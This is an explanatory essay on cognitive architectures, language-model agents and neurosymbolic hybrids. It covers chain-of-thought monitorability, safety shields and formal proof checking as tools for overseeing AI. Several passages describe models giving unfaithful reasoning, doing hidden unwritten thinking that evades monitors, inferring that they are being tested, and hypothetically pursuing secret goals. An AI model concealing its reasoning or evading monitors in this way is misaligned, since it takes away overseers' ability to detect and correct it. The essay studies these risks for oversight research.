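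This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly Holtman's own experience, and the conversation about lawful AI is hypothetical. Fashion is also hard to separate from capability, since machine learning became fashionable largely because it worked. The advertisement example helps to separate them, because if researchers ignore an old technique on a task where it works well, capability can't be the reason. As an exception, Holtman noted that companies often have to use older methods when regulators require them to explain decisions about job applicants. Outside pressure can therefore overcome fashion when the old technique is good enough.

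Interest in architectures survived into 2023 at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research ideas. Five people led by Robert Kralisch set out to study hybrids of neural and symbolic parts as a more interpretable alternative to deep learning. They planned a new architecture in which researchers could make a precise change to one module and follow its effects. After a month, they had worked mostly on concepts such as preference and abstraction, and were behind schedule, largely because of illness. One member wrote in their notes that older architectures had failed for many reasons, generally to do with scaling. The team wasn't trying to compete with mainstream systems, but the same member accepted that the new architecture would have to be somewhat competitive for its lessons to transfer. Even someone trying to revive architectures for safety thus attributed their decline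 mainly to limited capability.

### What the dates rule out

If safety researchers ignored cognitive architectures only because deep learning had overtaken them, the neglect should have begun after deep learning's first big successes. A useful marker is 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Marcus Hutter describes AIXI, an ideal agent that needs unlimited computing power |
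| 2007 | Shane Legg and Hutter define a measure of intelligence for any agent |
| 2008 | Steve Omohundro argues that agents with almost any goal will want more resources |
| 2011 | Peter de Blanc studies what happens to an agent's goals when its model of the world changes |
| 2012 | A neural network wins ImageNet |
| 2014 | MIRI publishes its agenda for almost any advanced AI |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol, and three safety agendas focus on current machine learning |

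Soares and Fallenstein cite all four theoretical works from before 2012. Hutter and Legg were trying to define intelligence rather than make it safe, but Omohundro and de Blanc were writing about problems that later became central to alignment. Theorists were therefore already working without reference to any particular architecture before deep learning took off. MIRI kept to this approach for some time afterwards. When it explained the approach in 2015, it mentioned the rapid progress of neural networks and gave the lack of theory behind them as a reason for doing more theory.

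Low expectations of symbolic AI might explain the early neglect, though deep learning's success can't. Statistical methods had been more successful in speech recognition for decades, and Yudkowsky had criticised programs built from bare tokens in 2002. According to the workshop report, Soar also didn't look powerful enough to be dangerous. A theorist with no opinion about neural networks could have ignored Soar in 2008 because it seemed weak.

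The events of 2016 fit the capability explanation much better. Amodei and colleagues published their list of problems in June, and Christiano published his argument in November. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight research areas for MIRI, all concerned with learning systems that become more intelligent and autonomous. When MIRI's theorists chose a more concrete kind of AI to work on, they chose the kind that was improving fastest. If they had wanted only a concrete system with goals they could examine, they could have chosen Soar.

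Most likely, abstraction and low expectations kept architectures out of early safety theory, and the success of learned models then kept them out of the more practical work that followed. Separate aims and fashion probably mattered most in explaining why nobody took easy steps such as using Soar as a test bed or asking its developers about inspection. The researchers' reasons for choosing other problems are on record, but it is an inference that those reasons also led them to pass over Soar. The people who set the early agendas could still confirm or correct it.

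## Language-model agents as a new kind of cognitive architecture

In spring 2023, programmers began building language-model agents. Each agent is a language model inside a program that keeps a goal, a plan and a memory between answers, and gives the model tools and a loop for planning and acting. In AutoGPT, one of the first, a user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly called GPT-4 to split the goal into subgoals, choose an action such as a web search, and judge whether each subgoal was finished.

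Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, called these programs "language model cognitive architectures". He compared them to ACT-R, with a language model selecting the next step of thought, as rule matching does in ACT-R. On this view, the approach that safety researchers had passed over had returned, now built on the most capable models available.

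Sumers, Yao and colleagues worked out the comparison in detail, mostly using Soar, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). They think the older architectures lost popularity partly because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only in domains that logical statements could describe. A language model eases both problems because it has already learned from the internet much of what programmers used to write by hand, and it accepts any text.

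### The parts and their counterparts in Soar

Suppose an agent orders stock for a warehouse. Between calls to the model, its program might keep this text:

```
goal      Keep at least 20 crates in bay 3. Spend no more than £500 a week.
beliefs   Bay 3 held 12 crates at 9:00. Supplier A charges £30 a crate.
plan      1. Count the crates again. 2. Order enough to reach 20.
tools     count_crates, order_crates, email_manager
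```

One cycle would go like this:

1. The program copies the relevant lines into a prompt and asks for the next step.
2. The model writes some text that ends with a command to count the crates in bay 3.
3. The program finds the command in the text and runs it.
4. The program adds the result, "Bay 3 holds 11 crates", to the beliefs and starts again.

Sumers and colleagues' comparison with Soar looks roughly like this:

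| Soar | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Text and variables that the program keeps between calls, such as the goal and recent observations |
| Production rules | The model's weights, plus the agent's ordinary code |
| Semantic memory | Stored facts or documents that the agent can look up |
| Episodic memory | A log of earlier events |
| Proposing, comparing and selecting operators | Suggesting actions, scoring them and choosing one |
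| Input and output | Tools, and text describing what they return |
| Learning new rules | Saving new code, or training the model further |

Few agents have all of these parts. SayCan, which controlled a kitchen robot, scored a fixed list of 551 skills, such as "find the apple", and had no memory for facts or events. Voyager, which played *Minecraft*, saved the skills it learned as code. Its routine for fighting zombies could call its routine for making a stone sword, and a programmer could read both.

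Most early agents prompted the model for a single action, so an observer could not see a list of the alternatives. Unless a programmer added a check for uncertainty, these agents also had no equivalent of Soar's impasse, because a language model produces a next word even when the options are evenly balanced.

The most important difference is in the second row of the table. Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as a "probabilistic production system". A traditional rule might turn the text X into X followed by Y. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible Y:

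P(Y | X)

Suppose that, given the warehouse prompt, the model has a 0.80 probability of counting the crates, 0.15 of ordering immediately and 0.05 of emailing the manager. Over a hundred runs, it would order without counting about fifteen times. In Soar, an engineer could look up the rules that favour counting, but in a language model their equivalent is spread over billions of parameters. Sumers and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage of the new approach.

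An overseer of a hand-written Soar agent can read both the entries in memory and the rules that use them. A language-model agent's entries are in plain English, which is easier to read than Soar's triples, but the overseer can't read most of the rules at all.

The designer of a language-model agent can control which memories the agent may change. For a shopping assistant, Sumers and colleagues suggest letting the agent add to its record of each customer but not alter the stock list or its own code. They consider changes to code much riskier than changes to stored facts, because the agent could introduce bugs or subvert what its designers intended. In 2023 they knew of no language-model agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or making decisions.

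### The case that such agents are safer

Two philosophers built a safety argument on the readable part. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A language-model agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences.
2. The surrounding program gives these sentences to the model and acts on the model's answers, so the sentences really do work as goals, beliefs and plans.
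3. Language models have enough common sense to pursue what a sentence means.
4. People can therefore set a goal by writing it down, and can spot a dangerous plan by reading it.
5. People will probably use these agents widely, because they are capable, easy to instruct and easy to understand.
6. The rise of these agents therefore makes it much less likely that people will lose control of an AGI.

The third premise is meant to deal with two familiar problems in training. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language-model agent would be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model wouldn't interpret that as flipping the brick. In another experiment, a system trained where keys were scarce learned to use them to open chests.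 When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them as if they were valuable in themselves. An agent that can reason in words should infer that the extra keys are useless. Yudkowsky wanted much the same from his 2001 design, in which subgoals were only beliefs about what would serve the main goal.

For the fourth premise, they point to Smallville, a simulated town of language-model agents. Each agent kept a "memory stream" of observations in English, and the model used the important ones to write a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the others for votes. Someone reading his plan could have known about the campaign before it started.

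Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also put numbers on the conclusion. They started with estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for four steps, each conditional on the steps before it: safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, some systems seek power, this grows until humanity is permanently disempowered, and the result is an existential catastrophe. The estimates multiply to about 10 per cent:

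0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1

They then cut the first and third numbers to a tenth and halved the second:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

That is 0.05 per cent, a 200-fold reduction. With milder cuts, they got 1.9 per cent, about a fivefold reduction. They offered these figures as illustrations, and the gap between them comes entirely from how much each version assumes that readable text helps. The calculation therefore shows how large the reduction would be if the premises were true, but it can't support the premises themselves.

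Herd was more cautious, and his main argument was about cost. Many alignment proposals require unusual kinds of training that developers might refuse to pay for. He expected developers to build language-model agents anyway, and thought that keeping their goals in English would add little expense. The program could put the goal back into the prompt as often as necessary, and ask a person to check any plan that might conflict with it. This partly answers Christiano's worry that competitors would abandon a safer but weaker kind of AI.

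But Herd did not think this was a complete solution. The agents' transcripts would soon be too long for people to read, so other software would have to search them. The text might also not accurately reflect the processing that produced it, and an agent's interpretation of its goals could drift as it learned.

A readable goal also doesn't stop someone from writing a harmful one. Kirk-Giannini later stressed, in reply to a critic, that the argument was about people losing control of AI, not about people using it to cause harm. An agent that faithfully follows a criminal's written instructions is therefore not a counterexample to it.

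The fifth premise has held up fairly well. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers increasingly deploy AI systems as agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the safest way to make agents more capable might be to give a model like GPT-4 better memory and tools, without greatly improving the model itself. Developers have improved the models too, which gives more reason to doubt the second premise.

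### Does the memory file drive the behaviour?

There is good reason to expect an agent's files to matter because, as Sumers and colleagues point out, a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. If the warehouse agent needs today's price from Supplier A tomorrow, the program has to store it outside the model, where people can read it.

An engineer can test this by changing a line. With 11 crates in the bay, the agent needs nine more, which cost £270 at £30 each. If the engineer changes the price to £60, nine crates cost £540 and break the weekly limit, so a working agent should order fewer or email the manager. An agent that still orders nine has ignored either the price or the limit. The test is easy to run and doesn't require access to the model's weights, but passing once doesn't guarantee the agent will respect the limit next week.

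The files can also be incomplete. The model trained to get high scores from reward models tended to put chocolate in recipes, though no instruction mentioned it. If training had similarly given the warehouse agent's model a preference for one supplier, that preference would be in the weights, and the overseer would find no mention of it in the goal, the beliefs or the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a stronger version of this worry, in which a future model has its own goals and writes plans that secretly serve them. They replied that the model isn't told that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone and wouldn't know which answers would steer the agent. It would also have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could see it.

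The first part of this reply is less convincing now. Sumers and colleagues predicted in 2023 that agents would come to rely on models trained specifically for use in agents, and such a model has plenty of information about its role. The signs that Claude Opus 4.6 could suspect it was being tested on coding problems also suggest that a model can infer a good deal about its situation.

The point about memory is better, because a plan that spans many calls does need to be stored. But a stored plan is only visible if whoever reads the memory recognises it, and a model that has the same tendencies in every call may not need to store a plan. A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised a related concern. When Christiano worked on a somewhat similar scheme, he worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed resource-intensive defences, and the reader saw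 no comparable discussion in the paper.

### Does the chain of thought give the real reasons?

The plan in an agent's file usually comes from a chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. If that text leaves out what influenced the answer, the overseer can read all of it and still misunderstand the plan.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning that supported the suggested answer without mentioning the remark. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried about this, because they thought agents would not receive biased prompts and because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reason seems weak, since an agent that reads emails and web pages will regularly encounter text meant to influence the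 reader.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model chose A without the hint but C with a hint pointing to C, the hint had almost certainly changed its answer, so an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned why the model gave that answer.

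This is strong evidence against treating the chain of thought as a complete list of reasons. It is weaker evidence about whether an overseer could spot a complicated harmful plan, because a model can follow a hint without needing to write down any reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between what influenced an answer and what steps the model took to reach it. A chain of thought can be a good guide to the steps even when it is a poor guide to the influences. As the title implies, though, a monitor can still fail when the task requires written reasoning.

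*Monitoring Monitorability*, by OpenAI researchers, covers a wider range of cases. It reports that in practical settings, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought does better than one that sees only the model's actions. It also found that leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, says that reading the reasoning can be "far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone.

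So an overseer learns something from reading the chain of thought, even though the hint experiments show that it often leaves out a factor that decided the model's answer.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI also published an encouraging finding in March 2026 that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their chains of thought contained when asked to. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models might also be bad at disguising their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but further training after the initial stage and more time to think both reduced it.

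Results from later in the year are less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain design changes, reasoned better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues admit that both measures are imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

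In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, whereas the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling the content of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI had no figures on how often models control their reasoning in this way in ordinary use.

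The 40-minute figure matters because part of the safety case assumes that a model can do only a little thinking without writing, so anything complicated has to pass through text that people can read. As models do more unwritten thinking, a wider range of plans may never appear in that text. Memory files also reveal less, since an agent that can finish more within one call has less to store between calls. An overseer could try to read the model's internal activations instead, but methods for doing so still miss a great deal.

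Outside researchers had noticed the change by September. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model reasoned less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

Training can also damage a chain of thought by accident. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write reasoning that scores well regardless of how it reached the answer. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that enough of this pressure would cause one. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a flawed reward for the task itself as another cause. A chain of thought is therefore less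 durable than one of Soar's hand-written rules, which stays in memory unchanged while chunking adds new rules beside it.

Many overseers can't read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the controls that AI companies offer, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original. Anthropic left the reasoning out by default for some models, including Fable and Mythos. The developer can still read the full reasoning, but a customer or regulator may have less to inspect than the owner of a Soar agent would.

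### The reply that partly reliable text still helps

Defenders of monitoring don't claim that the text is complete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) said that monitorability might be fragile, recommended using monitoring alongside existing safety methods, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes monitoring in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) as one layer of defence among several.

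An unreliable layer of monitoring can still be worth having. Suppose reading the reasoning catches six harmful plans out of ten, and watching the agent's actions catches five. If the two methods fail independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the plans, so together they catch eight out of ten. But if every plan that escapes the first monitor also escapes the second, the pair catches only six. A model that was trying to avoid detection, which is the case people worry about most, would probably make the failures less independent and so reduce the benefit of using both methods.

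The reply works best when the text contains something alarming. If an agent writes that it intends to break its spending limit, the overseer has a good reason to stop it, even if other agents have broken theirs without writing anything. Harmless-looking text is much weaker evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. With these indicators, an overseer would at least know when to stop relying on the text.

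According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. The text does help people oversee models now, but the next model's text may help less.

### Why this text differs from Soar's working memory

McDermott's renaming test gives opposite results for rule-based and language-model agents. The rule-based warehouse robot had an entry called "keep-people-safe" that no rule tested, so renaming it G2 changed nothing. If a language-model agent has "keep people safe" in its goal file, replacing the phrase with "G2" probably changes a lot, because the model responds to the English words. With the original phrase, the agent might move a crate away from a fire exit even though nobody wrote a rule about fire exits. The words now affect the agent's behavior as well as informing the programmer, which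 reduces the problem McDermott described.

The overseer, however, can no longer look up how the words affect the agent's decisions. In Soar, the person reading an entry and the process making the decision use the same symbol, and fixed rules determine its effects. A Soar version of the stock agent might have an entry for the weekly limit and a rule that rejects any order that would exceed it. An engineer could search for every rule that tests the limit, and a model checker could try to prove that the agent never selects an order that would exceed it.

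The language model turns "Spend no more than £500 a week" into activations, and its weights determine what happens next. It may treat the sentence as a strict limit in one prompt and as a preference in another, for example when an email says that the crates are urgent. No readable rule guarantees that the model and the person interpret the sentence the same way. If the model then writes "this order is within budget", that is also generated text. In Soar, an equivalent entry would exist only because some rule or input had created it, and an engineer could find out which.

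The program around a language model can have fixed rules too. If its code refuses any order taking the weekly total above £500, the limit holds whatever the model writes, provided the agent has no other way to spend money. An engineer can read, test and change that code. Sumers and colleagues recommend using such code sparingly, because it covers only the situations its designers anticipated.

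## Neurosymbolic hybrids and what each lets an overseer check

A neurosymbolic hybrid joins a neural network to a part that works on explicit symbols, rules or proofs. The stock agent becomes a simple hybrid once ordinary code enforces its £500 weekly limit.

Hybrids differ in where the symbolic part sits. It can check a finished piece of work, such as a proof, before anyone uses it. It can check each of the network's actions before the action takes effect. It can run the whole agent and query the network for knowledge it lacks. Or the network can run the agent and call symbolic tools, such as a calculator. In any of these designs, a network may also supply the symbols and get them wrong.

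For oversight, the position matters mainly because it determines whether the symbolic part can overrule the network.

### Proposer and checker

Mathematics is the best case for letting a network propose answers and a formal checker accept or reject them, because a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Lean is a programming language in which people can write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. This Lean statement means that the sum of two even numbers is even:

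```
theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". If m is twice some number a, and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice some number c. To prove this, a network has to supply c and show that the equation holds. If it proposes c = a + b, Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, confirms that each step follows from the rules and accepts the proof. If it proposes c = a × b, the equation is false for most numbers, so no valid proof exists and Lean rejects the attempt, but rejected attempts don't make an accepted proof less reliable.

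In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and it had a Lean version a day later. OpenAI published both, as it explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). That month OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this proof also came with a Lean version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

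A mathematician who distrusted OpenAI and its models could still rely on these results without following the proofs or knowing anything about the model. She would have to trust Lean's kernel, and she would have to read the statement and its definitions to be sure that Lean had checked the right claim. She could also run a Lean command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, to see whether it assumes something it shouldn't.

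The certificate covers only the theorem. If the model trained to please reward models had found the same proof, Lean would have accepted it too. Lean also doesn't record what a model did during its search, such as whether it used more computing power than its operators allowed. The proof is written entirely in explicit symbols, but they describe waves, so an overseer who read every line would learn nothing about the model's goals.

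The same applies when a network writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. If the specification covers only the list that a sorting program returns, a very slow program can pass. A program that sends a copy of the list elsewhere can also pass, unless the programming language prevents it.

This kind of hybrid loses little ability in mathematics, where the model can search in any way. Outside mathematics, it works only for tasks that someone can state formally. A person could write a specification for the stock agent's arithmetic, but not for whether its email to the manager was tactful.

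### How a shield works

A robot may need its actions approved several times a second, so it can't wait as long for a check as a mathematician can for a proof. A shield is a monitor that allows an action only if the system can still be kept within a safe set of states afterwards. The idea came from work on checking conventional control systems, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to agents that learn from rewards.

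The word "afterwards" is important. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield that waited until the next move was fatal would be too late. Their method therefore does most of its work in advance:

1. People write a specification of what must never happen and a rough model of what each action can lead to.
2. A program combines them into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment responds with any outcome the model allows.
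3. The program removes the unsafe states. It then removes every state from which the environment could force the agent into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
4. While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among the remaining states.

A small warehouse floor is enough to do this by hand:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
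| 1 | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| 2 | dry | wet | wet | stairwell |
| 3 | dry | dry | dry | dry |

The robot can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. A move into an outer wall leaves it in place. On a dry square, the robot always carries out the action it selects. On a wet square, it may slide one square to the right instead, whichever action it selects.

- At the start, the program removes D2, the stairwell, which leaves 11 squares.
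- In round one, it removes C2, because a robot there may slide into D2 whatever it does. That leaves 10.
- In round two, it removes B2, because a robot there may slide into C2. That leaves 9.
- In round three, every remaining square is dry, so the robot can at least stay put. Nothing drops out, and the program stops.

The safe set is the nine dry squares. Each square allows five actions, which gives 45 combinations of square and action, and the shield blocks seven of them: right from A2, down from B1, C1 and D1, and up from B3, C3 and D3. A simpler monitor that blocked only moves into the stairwell would let the robot enter B2, and two slides in a row would then take it down the stairs.

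The shield also makes some journeys longer. The robot could get from B1 to B3 in two moves through B2, but now it needs four, through column A.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, and once the valve opens it has to stay open for three seconds. Their shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and fill it. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shields took about two seconds or less to compute, and in most of the tests the shielded agents also learned faster.

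### What a shielded agent has learned

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. The second method works on a trained agent, but it can hide a bad policy. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, it may never learn to stop choosing the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even penalising unsafe choices doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

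A spotless record is therefore good evidence about the robot and shield together, but weak evidence about what the robot would do alone. An overseer can learn more by logging how often the shield intervenes. If the robot tries to drive into the stairwell every morning, someone should find out why, even though the shield always stops it.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) goes further by first verifying in which situations the robot's own policy is safe. The shield can change the robot's actions only in the remaining situations. The experiments had no safety violations and few overrides. With this method, an overseer can check part of the learned policy as well as its actions.

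### Shields that allow some risk

If the robot slides only once in a hundred moves on a wet square, blocking all wet squares may be too strict. At B2, the robot falls only if it slides twice, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. At C2, the probability of a fall is 0.01. A shield with a risk limit of 0.001 would allow the crossing at B2 and block the one at C2.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields with limits of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world with lava. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Without a shield, the agent also ended up with a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training, so an overseer who looked only at the final reward could have missed the accidents.

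Small risks also add up. A robot that crosses B2 a thousand times has about a 10 per cent chance of falling at some point. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore give the agent a "violation budget" for the whole run. With a budget of 0.0005, the robot could cross B2 about five times before the shield closed that route.

They also addressed the problem that engineers rarely know the true probabilities. Their shield uses a range of values that fit the data and is designed for the worst of them. Suppose engineers test a wet square ten times and the robot never slides. The simplest estimate of its chance of sliding is zero, but a standard 95 per cent interval goes up to about 31 per cent. After 20,000 tests without a slide, the upper end is about 0.02 per cent.

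These cautious shields met the required safety level in three small environments, each tested in two versions. Shields built from single estimates often missed it when there was little data, though the agents using them tended to earn good rewards. The cautious shields reduced the reward when data was scarce, and the smallest samples weren't enough to build one at all for a slippery version of *Pac-Man*. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a very low accident rate, so most of the assurance comes from the mathematical proof.

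Shields can improve an agent's performance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of past data. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones when there was little data, and about as well when there was plenty. With little data, an agent can't reliably tell which actions are bad, and the shield rules some of them out.

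### Shields for language-model agents

The stock agent ordered crates without counting them first in about 15 runs out of 100. A shield could prevent this by enforcing a rule that the agent must count before it orders. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls against rules about their sequence while the model is still generating the calls. *MENTOR* (2026) starts from a written manual of procedures. It blocks tool calls that violate the manual and advises the model on how to make progress with its task, since blocking alone may leave the agent stuck.

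Some developers instead ask a second language model to judge what the first one does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) argues that these verdicts vary from run to run. It proposes formal contracts that separate what the agent may assume about its environment from what it must guarantee in return.

These shields give an overseer a guarantee that a chain of thought can't. A rule that counting comes first holds for every order that goes through the shield, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. But the guarantee covers the tool calls, not their effects. A shield can check who an email is going to but not whether it is honest, and nobody has a model of readers' responses as exact as the map of the warehouse floor. If one of the tools can run any program the agent writes, a rule about tool calls may miss most of what the agent does.

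### Soar agents that consult a language model

In the next kind of hybrid, the symbolic part runs the agent. Soar has always needed people to supply its knowledge, and a language model can now supply some of it. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated office robot, built in Soar, that learned tasks from several sources, including instructions from a person. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) adds a way for this kind of agent to check a language model's suggestions before using them, and tests it on three chores.

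In the largest, the robot has to tidy a kitchen containing 35 objects, and it needs a goal for each. For a mug in the dish rack, the goal might be that the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed. The agent works like this:

1. It asks GPT-3 for a range of possible goals.
2. It simulates using each one, to see whether it can understand the sentence, find every object mentioned and do what the goal requires.
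3. It reports any problem to the model, for example "No. Cannot see a cabinet.", and gets new suggestions.
4. It asks GPT-4 to choose the most reasonable of the goals that passed.
5. If a person is available, it asks for a yes or no before acting.

The first two columns of figures show how much of each chore the robot completed without a person's help. With help it always reached 100 per cent, and the last two columns show how many words that help took.

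| Chore | Completed, basic prompting | Completed, with checks | Words, basic prompting | Words, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

The robot would have performed poorly without the checks. In the kitchen, more than 70 per cent of the model's responses were unusable, and only 13 per cent were both usable and what the user wanted. In the office, 85 per cent were unusable. Newer models would presumably do better than GPT-3, but they still lack information about what is in a particular kitchen unless someone provides it.

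The person's job also became much easier. Of the person's 127 words in the kitchen, 76 were the original instructions, and the other 51 were one-word answers, "yes" or "no", in 51 exchanges. With basic prompting, the person often had to describe the right goal in full. For the groceries, the person accepted 94 per cent of the suggestions, and someone who nearly always says yes may start answering out of habit, without reading carefully.

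The agent checks only whether it can understand the model's suggestion, find the objects involved and carry it out. A goal of storing the kitchen knives in a toy box would pass if the robot could see the box and pick up the knives, and only the person's refusal would stop it. Kirk and colleagues similarly argue that a person should keep a language model from misleading the agent.

The checks also couldn't supply missing facts. The robot did worst in the kitchen mainly because it couldn't tell a clean mug from a dirty one. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, the completion rate without human help rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent.

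After each success, the agent stored what it had learned. The second time, it completed each chore after a two-word instruction, without using the language model or asking the person anything. This helps oversight in one way, because the behaviour now comes from the agent's stored knowledge rather than a language model's suggestions. But if the person wrongly said yes the first time, the agent has stored the mistake and won't ask again.

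*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a similar Soar agent that treats a language model as one of several sources of knowledge and can ask a person to confirm a new fact from the model before acting on it. In both designs, an overseer can't tell why the model made a suggestion, but this matters less than in a language-model agent because the suggestion has no effect until the Soar agent adopts it as a goal.

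### Language models that write the rules

A language model can also write part of the symbolic system. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, a model turns a problem stated in plain English into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning system can use. In *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), models write the Soar rules for 100 water-jug problems. The system runs the rules in Soar, and a second language model suggests corrections based on the results.

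Without an example to follow, the models never produced a working set of rules. With one example, they succeeded on 55 to 66 per cent of the problems, and with feedback from Soar on 86 to 91 per cent. A deliberately basic set of hand-written rules solved 84 per cent within a limit of 500,000 decisions. The generated rules took about 15 decisions on average, compared with about 27,000 for the hand-written ones.

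An overseer can read and search these rules like any others in Soar. But the test checked only whether they reached the target in the problem they were written for, so a rule that behaved badly with different jugs could pass. McDermott's warning about names applies here too, because a language model will readily give a rule a sensible English name whether or not the rule does what the name suggests. There is also no programmer to ask what the rule was for.

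A language model could also translate an agent from one architecture to the other, so that an overseer could use Soar's tools on an ACT-R model or the reverse. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate a simple counting model six times in each direction. They report initial syntax error rates of 67 per cent from ACT-R to Soar and 72 per cent the other way. The mistakes included buffers that don't exist. Experts corrected the output and revised the prompts until the translations ran and counted properly.

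The published figures are hard to interpret because they show every attempt succeeding after two rounds of correction, yet give an average of 2.5 rounds in one direction and 2.2 in the other. The study also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to the quality of a translation made today.

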